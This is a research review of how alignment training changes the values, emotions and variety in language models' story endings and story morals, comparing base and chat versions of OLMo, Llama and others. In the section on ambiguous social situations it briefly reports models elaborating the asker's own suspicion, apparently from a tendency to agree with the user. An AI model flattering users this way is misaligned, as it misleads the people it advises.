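GPT-4o's story morals differ from people's, but comparing the two can't show which part of GPT-4o's training is responsible. A base model and its chat version have the same design and learned from the same initial body of text, so any difference in what they write should come from the later training. Comparing them is therefore the closest thing to an experiment on alignment. Researchers can do this only with models whose developers publish the base version, such as OLMo, Llama and Qwen. OpenAI has not published GPT-4o's base version, so outsiders can't test how it would interpret the novels in Wu and Piper's study.

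A base model and its chat version are hard to compare directly because they need different prompts. A chat model receives each request wrapped in special markers that show where the user's turn begins and ends, which a base model may not have learned to interpret. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports that the base version of a small Qwen3 model produced gibberish when given prompts in this format. The researchers then switched to plain text for the base model and kept the chat format for the chat version. With these prompts, the word "experience" appeared in 15 per cent of the base model's answers to introspective questions and 35 per cent of the chat model's. Some of that difference may come from the prompts. The researchers suggest, but had not tried, showing the base model a few worked examples in a matching format.

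Base models also follow instructions poorly. Asked for the moral of a novel, a base model might write a moral, a plot summary or a list of exam questions. Researchers who keep only the morals are selecting the output that most resembles a chat model's, but if they keep everything, they will find few values of any kind because much of the text isn't a moral. Including worked examples in the prompt helps with the format but can influence which values the model expresses. If three sample morals praise kindness, the model's own moral will probably do the same.

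Chat training also teaches much that is unrelated to harmlessness, such as keeping to a word limit and solving equations, so a difference between the base and chat versions shows the combined effect of all of this training. Developers sometimes release intermediate versions, which help identify the training stage where a change appeared. Researchers can learn more by training copies of one base model on different data.

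### Two near misses on values

Zhang and colleagues come closest to the missing study. They attribute the narrow range of values in leading models to alignment practices, and report that 11 of 21 prominent models varied less in their answers than the people of any country. But this compares differences among a country's people with differences in one model's answers to the same questions across invented situations. One person answering in all those situations would probably vary less than a whole country too. Their comparison of base and chat models doesn't settle the question either, because they report only a combined distance for all ten values, not the change in each one.

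Chen and Shen (2026), in *Value Alignment Tax*, measured individual Schwartz values before and after training. They gave models everyday scenarios with an action that supports or violates a value and asked how far the model endorsed the action. But they started with a model that had already had chat training, and they deliberately tried to suppress power, hedonism and stimulation and to strengthen security. Their results therefore can't show whether ordinary training for helpfulness lowers a value by accident.

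The missing test would be fairly easy to run, because OLMo's developers have released the base model and a version from each later stage. Researchers could give all of them the same plot summaries, each ending with the words "The moral of this story is". A base model can complete that sentence without following an instruction. The wording might make the answers sound more like fables, but it would do so for every version. Researchers could then label each answer as praise or blame to find the stage, if any, at which lessons in favour of ambition or enjoyment disappeared.

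### Less anger, more calm

In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) followed OLMo 32B through its whole training. In the role-playing study, this model became much less faithful to immoral characters after preference optimisation. That study left out the base version, which Li and colleagues included. They took 3,023 stories from *The New Yorker*, 230 from supervised writing workshops and 100 from StoryStar, a website where anyone can publish. They cut each story off after 40, 60, 80 or 90 per cent of its sentences, had each version of the model write five continuations, and compared these with the author's ending.

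One measure that Li and colleagues use is how unevenly a story changes topic. A program turns each sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and calculates the distance from each sentence to the next. The researchers then divide the standard deviation of these distances by the average distance. If the distances alternate between 1.0 and 1.2, the average is 1.1, the standard deviation is 0.1 and the result is about 0.09. If every distance is the same, the result is zero. A high result means that the story stays on one topic and then jumps to another.

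The endings in *The New Yorker* averaged 0.105. The base model's continuations were 8.0 per cent lower, the SFT version's 15.1 per cent lower, and those of the last two versions 22.2 per cent lower. The final model moves through its topics at least as fast as the magazine's writers, with a slightly longer average step, but its steps are more alike. Shuffling the sentences lowered the figure by 0.023 for the *New Yorker* endings but by only 0.005 for the final model's, so its stories have little rhythm.

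Li and colleagues also used a classifier to label each sentence with its main emotion. The table shows the percentage of sentences in the *New Yorker* endings with each kind of emotion. Conflict covers anger, annoyance, disapproval and disgust. The final training stage uses tasks with checkable answers.

| Emotion | Authors | Base | After SFT | After DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 20.0 | 46.7 | 10.6 | 8.4 | 7.7 |
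| Surprise and curiosity | 21.0 | 32.5 | 26.0 | 13.6 | 13.0 |
| Fear and nervousness | 8.0 | 2.1 | 8.6 | 10.2 | 10.3 |
| Sadness and loss | 8.6 | 2.0 | 9.0 | 11.0 | 10.9 |
| Warmth | 6.4 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 5.6 |
| Neutral | 28.7 | 13.2 | 35.0 | 43.1 | 45.1 |
| Other | 7.3 | 2.0 | 6.4 | 8.0 | 7.5 |

Conflict was already at about half the authors' level after SFT. Surprise and curiosity stayed above the authors' level until DPO, which cut them by almost half. Neutral sentences became more common at every stage.

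Chat training doesn't seem to have made the stories nicer. The final model's continuations contain more fear and sadness and slightly less warmth than the authors' endings. There is also no sign that enjoyment disappeared. The labels closest to it, such as amusement, desire and excitement, fall under "other", which is about as common in the final model's text as in the authors'. This is weak evidence, because "other" also includes pride, relief and embarrassment, and the classifier misses most of the amused sentences.

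Power is not tied to a particular emotion. "She signed the papers that removed her brother from the board" is about power but is emotionally neutral, while "He was furious that the bus was late" is angry but has nothing to do with power. A model could therefore express much less anger than before and still write about ambition just as often.

### How far to trust the base model's figures

The drop in conflict from 46.7 to 10.6 per cent probably exaggerates the effect of SFT, because the base model's continuations of *New Yorker* stories look odd. They average 498 words in 12 sentences, about 41 words per sentence, compared with 16 for the human writers. On StoryStar, the base model's sentences are shorter, at about 23 words, and the emotions in its text are much less extreme. Li and colleagues think the base model learned its strong emotions from common kinds of web writing. Alternatively,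 some of its text may have become incoherent. They sampled words at a setting that raises the chance of unlikely words above the model's own probabilities. This may harm a base model's text more, because a base model spreads its probabilities more widely.

The base model received only the beginning of the story, while the later versions were also told to continue it in the same style. To check the effect of this difference, Li and colleagues gave the base model the same instruction as plain text. On the *New Yorker* stories, conflict, surprise and curiosity together then accounted for 68.9 per cent of its sentences, down from 79.0 per cent. They accounted for 36.5 per cent of the SFT version's sentences, so the prompt explains only part of the difference.

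The prompt mattered much more for style. Li and colleagues measured how much writing style varied between stories, setting the authors' variation at 1. The base model scored 3.02 without the instruction and 0.70 with it, while the SFT version scored 0.52. The prompt therefore accounted for more than nine-tenths of the apparent narrowing between the base model and SFT. It had this effect only with the *New Yorker* stories.

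For topic changes, the check strengthens the evidence that chat training caused the later shortfalls. With the instruction, the base model scored 0.100 on the *New Yorker* stories, almost the same as the authors' 0.101 in that comparison, so its 8 per cent shortfall seems to have come from the missing instruction.

The comparison between SFT and DPO is the cleanest because all versions from SFT onward received the same prompts. Between the two, neutral sentences rose from 35.0 to 43.1 per cent and surprise and curiosity fell from 26.0 to 13.6 per cent, but conflict fell by only about two percentage points.

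Li and colleagues write that the final model ends up farther from the authors than the base model was, and on the opposite side, for conflict, surprise and neutral sentences. Their figures support this only for neutral sentences, and barely, with the gap going from 15.5 points below the authors to 16.4 points above them. For conflict, the gap shrank from 26.7 points above the authors to 12.3 points below them.

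OLMo may also be an extreme case. Li and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of three other models on the *New Yorker* stories. The combined share of conflict, surprise and curiosity fell from 67.6 to 38.9 per cent in Qwen2.5 32B, from 68.4 to 35.3 in Llama 3.1 8B and from 55.1 to 32.8 in Gemma 3 12B. The *New Yorker* writers' share is 41.0 per cent. By this measure of emotion, chat training brought all four models closer to people, in contrast to the title of a study by Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*. OLMo fell the furthest, from 79.2 to 20.7 per cent, and ended about 20 points below the writers, while the other three ended less than 9 points below.

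### Stories with the strongest feelings lost the most

The result most relevant to avoidance is that the final model fell furthest short of the authors' endings on the most emotional stories. In the authors' endings, conflict, surprise and curiosity together made up 41.0 per cent of sentences in *The New Yorker*, 26.5 per cent in the workshop stories and 23.2 per cent on StoryStar. The final model's share was 20.3 points lower on the *New Yorker* stories, but only 6.7 and 5.6 points lower on the other two. The gap between the most and least emotional sources shrank from 17.8 points in the authors' endings to 3.3 in the model's.

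The model therefore wrote with about the same emotional force whatever it had read. A model that avoids a value would likewise fall short mainly where the value is common. The emotion results are averages over whole collections, so they can't show whether the model fell short on the individual stories that most called for anger or surprise. Li and colleagues could check this with their existing data by sorting the stories by the emotions in the part the model had read. Anyone with access to the continuations could do the same for the values of power and pleasure.

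Li and colleagues didn't ask readers whether the continuations felt flat. The classifier makes plenty of mistakes, though it agreed reasonably well with people's labels (kappa = 0.68). Random mistakes are unlikely to have created the gap, because they would make the authors and the model look more alike than they are. But the classifier could have created it by misreading machine-written prose in particular, and nobody has ruled that out.

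### Pleasant poems and original ones

West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, asked people to judge four-line poems on everyday topics. The poems came from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model and two chat versions of it, one trained by Meta and the other, Tulu 3, by the Allen Institute for AI.

West and Potts chose five poems at random from each model on each of four topics: coffee, sleep, weather and smartphones. People recruited through the survey site Prolific saw two poems at a time and judged which was more original, which was more pleasant or which they preferred. Each person answered only one of these questions about a pair, so that how pleasant they found a poem wouldn't affect how original they judged it to be. With four topics and three questions, there were 12 contests, each with 15 poems and 60 comparisons. West and Potts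 used the comparisons to rank the poems in each contest and named the top one the winner.

| Contests won (of 4) | Base | Meta's chat version | Tulu 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most original | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Most pleasant | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Most preferred | 1 | 1 | 2 |

If the three models wrote equally original poems, the base model would win all four contests only about once in 81 tries, so its advantage in originality is probably real. The evidence on pleasantness is weaker, because a base model that was just as pleasant as the others would still win none of the four contests about one time in five.

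Across the contests, people tended to prefer more pleasant poems (rank correlation 0.34), while originality had a correlation close to zero with preference (−0.08). Preference optimisation with raters like these would push a model towards pleasant poems but not towards original ones. West and Potts suggest this as an explanation but did not test it by training a model on these judgements.

A preference for pleasant writing need not discourage pleasure as a value, and it might encourage it. In the coffee examples, the base model's poem is about caffeine acting on the brain and ends "wake up brain!", while the poem by Tulu 3, the chat model, celebrates the aroma and calls coffee "a soothing friend". Tulu 3's poem is more conventional, but it is also more about enjoyment. Similarly, a rater who likes pleasant writing might welcome a moral about savouring life and reject one about crushing one's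 rivals. This preference could therefore help explain a shortage of power as a value in story morals, but it is a poor explanation for a shortage of hedonism.

West and Potts found a simpler case of lost variety when they asked each model 1,500 times for a random whole number from 0 to 10. The base models' answers were fairly evenly spread, whereas Meta's chat versions answered 7 most of the time. Since 7 was already the base models' most common answer, training seems to have strengthened an existing tendency. None of these numbers is socially contested, so a model can lose an answer without any training signal against it.

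### More predictable sentences

Sui (2026), in *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers*, measured how predictable a model's own fiction is to that model, compared with a professional's. The study used 28 models and two collections of stories, one from *The New Yorker* and one from writing workshops. At each point in a story, a model was given the text so far and wrote a passage as long as the author's next sentence. Sui then calculated how improbable the model's passage and the author's sentence each were under the same model.

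The main figure is a model's average surprisal for the author's words divided by its average surprisal for its own words. Surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave a word. If a model gives each of its own words a probability of one half and each of the author's words a probability of one quarter, the ratio is 2. On the *New Yorker* stories, the ratio was between 2.12 and 2.33 for base models and between 2.07 and 3.90 for their chat versions.

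The ratio rose in nine of the 11 pairs of base and chat models. It rose most in Gemma 3 4B, from 2.21 to 3.90. In OLMo 3 32B it rose from 2.15 to 2.99. It hardly changed in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Small 24B, so not every kind of chat training produces the effect. Within some families, the effect was weaker in larger models. In OLMo 2, for example, the ratio rose by 38 per cent in the smallest model and 8 per cent in the largest.

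A model nearly always assigns a higher probability to its own writing than to someone else's, because it chose the words by their probability. Sui therefore relies more on another measure, which compares a sentence's probability given the story so far with its probability without that context, to show how closely the sentence follows from what came before. All the models followed the context more closely than the human writers did, but chat training made little difference. On the *New Yorker* stories, the gap grew in seven pairs, shrank in three and stayed the same in one. The gaps were roughly 1.5 to 2.6, and only one changed by more than 0.2. The claim that chat training makes fiction more predictable therefore depends mostly on the measure that Sui trusts less.

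Predictable fiction can also centre on power, as in the very predictable plot of a tyrant who rises, grows careless and falls.

### Opinions that settle early

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment instead of comparing finished models. They took four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families and trained copies of each on different data. At regular intervals during training, they asked the models 550 questions on 11 disputed topics, such as immigration and abortion. The models answered each question five times, and GPT-4o judged whether each answer supported the position in question, opposed it or stayed neutral. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these judgements and agreed with 92 per cent.

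The study measures stances on public issues, not Schwartz values. Support for immigration, for example, might express universalism, self-direction or a wish for cheap labour. But the experiment shows at which stage of training a model's answers to contentious questions change.

When Bhatia and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 3B on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with an older version of ChatGPT, the average probability of a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38. It was close to its peak after 9 per cent of the training steps. When they trained the same base model on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers, the probability of a neutral answer rose by only 0.01, while the probability of an answer supporting immigration rose by 0.15.

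The models learned the stances in their training examples. In WildChat, 72.3 per cent of the examples related to the test topics were neutral, while in Alpaca 67 per cent were supportive. Nobody compiled either dataset to teach a view on immigration. WildChat's neutrality probably comes from the chatbot that wrote its answers, which often declined to take sides. SFT can therefore pass an older model's caution to a new one before anyone collects preference data.

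Bhatia and colleagues then applied preference optimisation, using two popular datasets. One was HH-RLHF, a set of human preferences that Anthropic collected to make a model helpful and harmless. Stances on abortion hardly changed with either dataset. Bhatia and colleagues argue that this is because the preferred and rejected answers in such data usually express similar values and differ mainly in length, tone and style, so training on them does little to change a model's stance.

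Some of their other results show more than the "minimal to no" change they describe. They tested PPO, DPO and SimPO, a variant of DPO, on three topics with the other dataset, UltraFeedback. Neutral answers became less likely in all nine combinations of method and topic, by between 0.05 and 0.24. With SimPO, support on climate change rose by 0.27, which is more than two-thirds of the rise in neutrality that they treat as a large effect of SFT. If anything, preference optimisation made these models less reluctant to take a position.

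Preference optimisation can change a model's stances a great deal when the preferred and rejected answers take opposing positions. Bhatia and colleagues wrote a new dataset of 9,453 questions, each with one answer for a position and one against. When they marked the supportive answers as preferred, DPO raised Llama 3 3B's support for immigration by 0.53 and SimPO raised it by 0.15. PPO left it unchanged, probably because PPO penalises drifting from the SFT version. When they marked the opposing answers as preferred, DPO moved the model only part of the way towards opposition, because SFT had already made those answers unlikely.

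These results partly fit what happened to OLMo's stories. If preferred and rejected answers differ mostly in tone and style, preference optimisation should change tone and style, and DPO did make OLMo's fiction more neutral and less surprising. DPO's effect on villains is harder to explain this way, because the role-playing study scored how well a character's words fitted the profile. OLMo's preference data may have contained a clear contrast between kind and unkind answers, or a milder tone may have been enough to lower the villains' scores.

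It is unclear whether preference data contain any such contrast for power and pleasure. Researchers could check by labelling the values in the preferred and rejected answers of a public dataset, as Bhatia and colleagues did for stances. If answers that favour ambition or enjoyment are rejected no more often than others, ordinary preference optimisation would be unlikely to remove those values in particular.

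### When helpfulness training lowered compassion

Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) report in *Helpfulness Hurts* that training a model to be helpful weakened its existing compassion for animals. This is an unselfish value, closest to universalism in Schwartz's scheme.

They started with a version of Llama 3.1 8B that had been further trained on 3,000 artificial examples of compassionate reasoning about animals, rather than with an ordinary base model. They then ran SFT on two copies, one with 5,000 examples from Dolly, a general set of questions and answers, and the other with 5,000 programming examples. The test, ANIMA, consists of practical questions that affect animals. Another language model judges the replies on criteria such as whether they recognise that animals can suffer.

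The starting model scored 60.2 per cent on the 30 English questions. After helpfulness training the score was 35.7 per cent, and after programming training it was 65.2 per cent, which is not significantly different from the starting score. The helpfulness-trained model also scored lower on questions in other languages, although all the new training was in English.

In one ANIMA question, a farmer asks how to manage wild horses that are damaging his land. The helpfulness-trained model recommended culling and fencing, gave a cost per animal, and scored zero. The programming-trained model also suggested culling but mentioned ethical concerns, fertility control and rehoming, and scored 100 per cent. The farmer hadn't asked about ethics, so ANIMA partly measures whether a model raises a moral concern unprompted. This makes it a closer measure of what a model expresses by default than a questionnaire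 would be.

The low score may also reflect worse answers in general. On ANIMA's control questions, the helpfulness-trained model scored 22 per cent, compared with 56 per cent for the starting model and 78 per cent for the programming-trained one. Dolly has well-known faults, including spelling mistakes and poorly written answers. Seawell and colleagues repeated the comparison with a different helpfulness dataset and with reinforcement learning, in which a reward model scores a model's own answers. Compassion was again lower after helpfulness training (15.4 per cent) than after programming training (30.3 per cent). But this time both scores were far below the starting model's, and the two copies had different reward models, so the type of data may not explain the difference.

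Seawell and colleagues' results on moral reasoning in general are inconsistent. On 67 English scenarios about difficult moral choices, the programming-trained model beat the helpfulness-trained one by 25.5 points. When they reran the same scenarios in a three-language test, the English gap was only 2.8 points and not statistically significant. They attribute the lack of an overall advantage across the three languages mainly to the Hindi scenarios, but that can't explain why the English gap shrank. The result for animals is more consistent, since it appeared in English and in the other languages.

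Seawell and colleagues conclude that helpfulness training can erode any value that its data leave out. If so, a model could come to express power or pleasure less because few requests for help involve them, even if no rater disapproved of them. But they tested only one value, which the model had just learned from 3,000 examples. An ordinary base model has been trained on many novels, memoirs and advertisements about ambition and enjoyment, so a few thousand helpful answers may not erode those values as easily.

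## Is the cause a penalty on contested values or a pull towards the commonest reading?

Either a penalty on power or a pull towards the most common reading would make lessons about power rarer across a mixed set of novels. But on a story that most readers take to be about power, a penalty would lower the share of lessons about power, while a pull towards the most common reading would raise it. Nobody seems to have published that comparison. Indirect evidence supports some pull towards familiar text, and it supports a penalty on malice more clearly than one on power or pleasure.

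### The rival explanations

Alignment training could penalise contested values. If raters mark down morals about ambition or enjoyment, the model learns to avoid them whatever the story says. Alternatively, training could make likely readings more likely and rare ones rarer, regardless of their content. Morals about power would then become scarcer only because few readers mention them. They could also be scarce already after pretraining, because the books and web pages that a base model learns from seldom draw lessons in favour of power.

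The table shows how often each explanation predicts that a model will mention power, compared with human readers of the same story.

| Explanation | Base model | Chat model, few readers see power | Chat model, most readers see power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on contested values | Same as readers | Less often | Less often |
| Sharpening | Same as readers | Less often | More often |
| Pretraining text | Less often | Less often | Less often |

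The word "moral" might also explain the gap, since it invites a lesson about kindness or honesty. But Wu and Piper asked people for a moral too, so the word can't explain the gap alone, though it could contribute if models react to it more strongly than people do. The request for widely accepted values, which only the models received, would also favour such lessons. To measure how much the wording matters, researchers could ask people and models what a story shows about how life works, without using the word "moral".

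### How a reward changes probabilities

Preference optimisation favours answers with high rewards but charges the model for drifting from its starting point. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the standard formula for the model that strikes the best balance:

new probability of an answer ∝ base probability × exp(β × reward)

∝ means "proportional to", so after the multiplication the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. A larger β gives the reward more weight relative to the penalty for drifting from the base model. "Base" here means the model at the start of reward training, usually the SFT version, so the base probabilities already include any bias that SFT introduced.

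*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the formula above from the quantity that training maximises. In the notation used here, that quantity is the average reward minus 1/β times the average of log(new probability ÷ base probability). At the maximum, moving a little probability from one answer to another brings no gain, so reward − (1/β) × log(new ÷ base) must be equal for every answer. Rearranging gives log(new) = log(base) + β × reward + a constant, which is the same formula in logarithms.

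The formula changes the odds between two answers only when their rewards differ. If β is 1 and one answer's reward is one unit lower, its odds against the other fall to about 37 per cent of their former value. The formula therefore doesn't favour common answers by itself. It concentrates the output on them only if they also tend to get higher rewards.

The formula doesn't cover SFT. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that SFT doesn't inherently narrow a model's output. The output can end up less or more varied than the target, depending on the model and the data.

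### A worked case

As a hypothetical example, suppose a story allows only two readings, one about power and one about kindness, and the base model gives each reading as often as human readers do. If 7 per cent of readers see power, the odds of a power reading are 7 to 93, or about 0.075.

A penalty of one unit, with β at 1, multiplies these odds of 0.075 by 0.37, which gives 0.028, or a share of 2.7 per cent. Sharpening raises the odds to a power. An exponent of 1.39 gives 0.027, which is also a share of 2.7 per cent. The story morals, as Gemini labelled them, show a fall of about this size, and its size alone is not enough to tell which process caused it.

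The next table applies the same penalty and the same exponent to other stories.

| Readers who see power | After the penalty | After sharpening |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| 30% | 14% | 24% |
| 50% | 27% | 50% |
| 60% | 36% | 64% |
| 80% | 60% | 87% |

An average over many stories can't separate the two explanations, because the size of the penalty and the strength of the sharpening are both unknown, and a researcher could adjust either to match the average. Stories mainly about power can separate them, because once more than half of readers see power, sharpening can't lower its share in this two-reading case. Fifty outputs for one such story would usually be enough to distinguish a share of 36 per cent from one of 64 per cent.

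Training could also do both. To measure each effect, researchers could use stories that range from barely about power to mainly about it, and plot the chat model's log odds against the base model's. A penalty would lower the whole line without changing its slope. Sharpening would make the line steeper, but it would still pass through the point where both models' odds are even. The slope would therefore measure the sharpening, and the drop at even odds would measure the penalty.

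Real stories allow more than two readings, so 50 per cent isn't always the dividing line. If 40 per cent of readers draw a lesson about power, the same sharpening raises that share to 53 per cent when the other readers split evenly among six lessons, but lowers it to 36 per cent when they all draw the same one. Researchers would therefore also need to know how common the competing readings are.

Wording is a more awkward complication, because the formula applies to complete answers rather than to readings. Suppose again that 60 per cent of the base model's morals are about power, but in six different wordings with 10 per cent each, and that the kindness moral is always worded the same way. Sharpening now lowers the share of morals about power to 47 per cent, because each of their wordings is rarer than the single sentence about kindness. A value that lacks a stock phrase could therefore become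 less frequent even when it is the most common reading. Before treating such a fall as a penalty, researchers would have to check how varied the base model's wording is for each reading.

### Raters' taste for familiar text

In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) propose that common answers earn higher rewards because the people who rate answers prefer familiar text, a tendency they call typicality bias. They cite psychological research in which people like things more after repeated exposure and judge easy-to-read text to be truer and better.

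They write the reward as the true quality of an answer plus α times the logarithm of its base probability. If α is zero, familiarity adds nothing to the reward. Putting this reward into the formula raises the base probability to the power 1 + α × β, so any positive α sharpens the output. When β is 1, an α of 0.39 gives the exponent of 1.39 in the worked case. When several answers are equally good, as several morals for a novel may be, the most familiar one is the most likely output.

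To estimate α, the researchers used HelpSteer, a collection of chatbot answers that people had rated separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They selected 6,874 pairs of answers to the same request with equal correctness ratings. Within these pairs, the answer to which a base model assigned a higher probability tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 using one base model and 0.65 using another, each with a margin of 0.07.

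However, equally correct answers can still differ in quality. A clear, well-organised answer may be both easier to predict and more helpful, in which case raters are rewarding clarity rather than familiarity. The estimates also use the average log probability per token (a word or piece of a word), whereas the formula uses the probability of the whole answer. The estimates therefore support a positive α but can't be used in the formula to predict how much a model's morals will narrow. HelpSteer contains general requests, so it doesn't show whether raters have the same preference when judging interpretations of novels.

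If the bias is real, collecting more ratings won't remove it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* points out that even a reward model that learned raters' preferences perfectly would learn the bias too. The random numbers that West and Potts collected fit this account, but they fit any other process that sharpens output just as well.

Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, tested the related idea that training which makes a model's writing more predictable also makes it prefer predictable writing. They followed two families of small models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, from the base model through SFT and DPO. Each version wrote 20 very short stories for each of ten prompts. A base model from the other family then scored how surprising each word or piece of a word was. The SFT and DPO versions' stories were less surprising than the base model's, by 7 to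 9 per cent in OLMo-2 and 24 to 25 per cent in Zephyr.

Each version also judged which story was better in 200 pairs written by the other model family. No trained version favoured the more predictable story by even one percentage point more than its base model did. The estimate is imprecise because there were only ten prompts, and the true increase could be as large as about five points for the pairs that differed most.

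These results are some evidence against the claim that raters' taste is the main cause of narrowing. When models from the other family were the judges, almost all of the drop in surprise happened during SFT, before the models had learned from any preference pairs, and DPO added nothing to it. The results don't refute typicality bias, because the judges were chat models rather than people or reward models, and a chat model might write in the style that raters like without applying that taste when it judges. But the results suggest that much of the narrowing comes from the examples that models imitate.

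### Elias the lighthouse keeper

Sharpening towards the most common output also fails to explain why models' stories repeat the same few names, jobs and settings. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, collected 20,000 stories by giving four models bare requests such as "Write a story". The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4-Mini and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model. Of the stories, 88.3 per cent contained at least one of just 11 words. These included the names Elias, Mara and Elara and jobs such as clockmaker and librarian. Half of the stories mentioned a lighthouse.

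These words are rare in human writing. "Elias" appears about 900 times as often in the models' stories as in a collection of 2,700 contemporary novels. They are also uncommon in the web text that OLMo 3 learned from, and only about 4 per cent of the stories in its later training data contain any of them. The models therefore can't simply be copying the most common kind of story they saw.

Hamilton and Mimno found the words in 3.0 per cent of the stories used for SFT in OLMo 3's later training, 8.0 per cent of those used for DPO and 10.9 per cent of those used for reinforcement learning. Preference training may therefore have led the model to use the words often, even though few examples contained them. But DPO uses pairs of answers, and Hamilton and Mimno counted only the preferred answer in each pair. If the rejected stories mention lighthouses just as often, the pairs would not have trained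 the model to favour lighthouses.

They also counted words in the training data but didn't sample stories from the base model. A name can be rare in fiction as a whole and still be the most likely one after a bare request for a story, and sharpening acts on the probability given the request. Sampling base OLMo's answers to the same five requests would show whether the lighthouse was already its most common setting.

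Hamilton and Mimno suggest another cause but leave it for others to test. Many stories in OLMo 3's later training data are fan fiction or contain adult content. If training teaches models to avoid copyrighted characters and sex, stories about lighthouse keepers may be among the few safe ones left. A penalty on some kinds of content would then have made the remaining stories more alike. Story morals could narrow in the same way, with lessons about perseverance and justice replacing riskier ones. Uniform output therefore doesn't prove that training is neutral about content.

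### Settling on one reading

Chat models often settle on one interpretation of an ambiguous situation. For *What Did They Mean?* (2026), Yuan, Han and colleagues wrote 24 questions about unclear social situations, such as a supervisor who had turned cold for no stated reason. GPT-4o, Claude Opus and Gemini Flash each answered every question once, in March 2025. Only 9 of the 72 answers left the interpretation open.

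The standard was strict because an answer failed if it recommended an action that made sense under only one interpretation, even if it acknowledged others. A smaller share of answers, 29 of 72, settled on a single account of what had happened or what someone meant. One researcher coded the answers. No people answered the same questions, so we can't tell whether a friend giving advice would have been more careful.

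The question's framing affected which account the models chose. They developed the asker's own suspicion into a fuller story in 36 per cent of first-person cases and 19 per cent of third-person ones. A pull towards one standard reading of the situation wouldn't by itself produce that difference. A tendency to agree with the user probably contributes to it, but a question about a story's moral usually doesn't include a user's opinion to agree with.

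A one-sentence moral has room for only one or two ideas, whoever writes it, so a model that commits to one reading in an answer won't necessarily give that reading every time. Over a hundred answers, it could still reproduce the whole range of human readings. Sharpening concerns that range, which Yuan and colleagues didn't measure because they collected one answer per question from each model.

In *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) use "ambiguity collapse" for cases where a model picks one meaning although several are legitimate. Their argument is conceptual, but they give the example of a tutoring chatbot that explained the green light in *The Great Gatsby* as a yearning for the past and a hope of reuniting with Daisy. Readers also connect the light with money and social rank, so this is a small example of a model leaving out a contested reading. However,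 the chatbot was apparently speaking as Gatsby, who might well have left out money and rank himself.

Newer models also have trouble with literary ambiguity. In *The LALA Benchmark*, Foster, McGillivray and colleagues (2026) had experts write 236 questions on language and literature and score the answers of 17 models. Claude Fable 5 did best, with 72.3 per cent of the available marks. The average on literary analysis was 35.1 per cent. An automated judge also scored answers to reworded versions of the questions. It rated literary answers high on relevance (83.7 per cent) but low on how much of the expert's answer they covered (27.6 per cent).

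Foster and colleagues observe that models often failed to check a familiar interpretation against the passage. One question quotes a speech by Othello and asks how it shows his jealousy, but in the speech he is expressing tenderness and does not yet suspect anything. A model that explains the jealousy is relying on the play's best-known theme and the question's false premise instead of the quoted lines. If models treat power the same way, they might miss it even in a scene that is plainly about power when the work is famous for something else.

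Chat training can't explain all of this. The two base models in the test scored only about 2.5 per cent, far below their chat versions. This is probably partly because they received questions without worked examples, but the scores don't support the idea that chat training removed an existing ability to explain several readings.

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared labels from models and human coders, and found that different models disagreed with one another much more on texts that had also divided people. This complicates the idea that models converge on one reading, but it is consistent with sharpening. If one model's base version leans 55 to 45 towards a reading and another's leans 45 to 55, strong sharpening could turn those splits into 77 to 23 and 23 to 77. Each model's own answers would then be more uniform, but the two models would disagree more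 often.

### Love, freedom and pretraining

Christian and colleagues show that pretraining can shift the values of a reward model, which is supposed to represent human raters. They studied ten leading reward models built on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. For questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", they had each model score every token in its vocabulary as a possible answer. They then compared the scores of two groups of words that psychologists use: communion (relationships with others) and agency (pursuing one's own goals).

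| Average among the ten highest-scoring tokens | Built on Gemma | Built on Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Communion, such as "love" and "harmony" | 5 | 3.67 |
| Agency, such as "freedom" and "opportunity" | 0 | 2.33 |

The agency words concern freedom, success and ability, so they are closer to Schwartz's self-direction and achievement than to power, which concerns dominance and status. Self-direction is more common in chat models' story morals than in people's, so a low score for agency wouldn't explain a shortage of power in the models' morals.

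The difference between the two families goes back to their pretraining. Before any chat training, a small Gemma model and a small Llama model already differed in the same direction in the probabilities they gave to the two groups of words. Christian and colleagues also compared chat versions of various sizes, and in all 21 pairings of a Llama with a Gemma, Llama leaned towards "freedom" and Gemma towards "love".

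They then trained their own reward models from the two families on the same preference data. The gap was widest at the start, narrowed during roughly the first third of training and then stopped changing. It never closed with one dataset of about 77,000 preferences. Reducing it substantially took about 100,000 pairs from another source, and an existing pair of reward models, trained by a different method, still differed after more than 630,000 pairs.

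A preference learned in pretraining can therefore affect a chat model twice. It enters the formula through the base probability, and again through the reward if the reward model started as the same kind of network. Someone who looked only at the final reward scores might mistake this inherited preference for a penalty that human raters imposed.

In the same experiment, training on the preference data raised the Gemma reward model's scores for agency words such as "choice" and lowered them for communion words such as "neighbors". The Llama model's scores rose for communion words such as "families" and fell for agency words such as "decision". If the raters had simply disliked agency, both models' scores for agency words should have fallen. Instead, the data seem to have moved both models towards a mixture of agency and communion. This is evidence against a general penalty on self-directed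 values, but not against a penalty on dominance.

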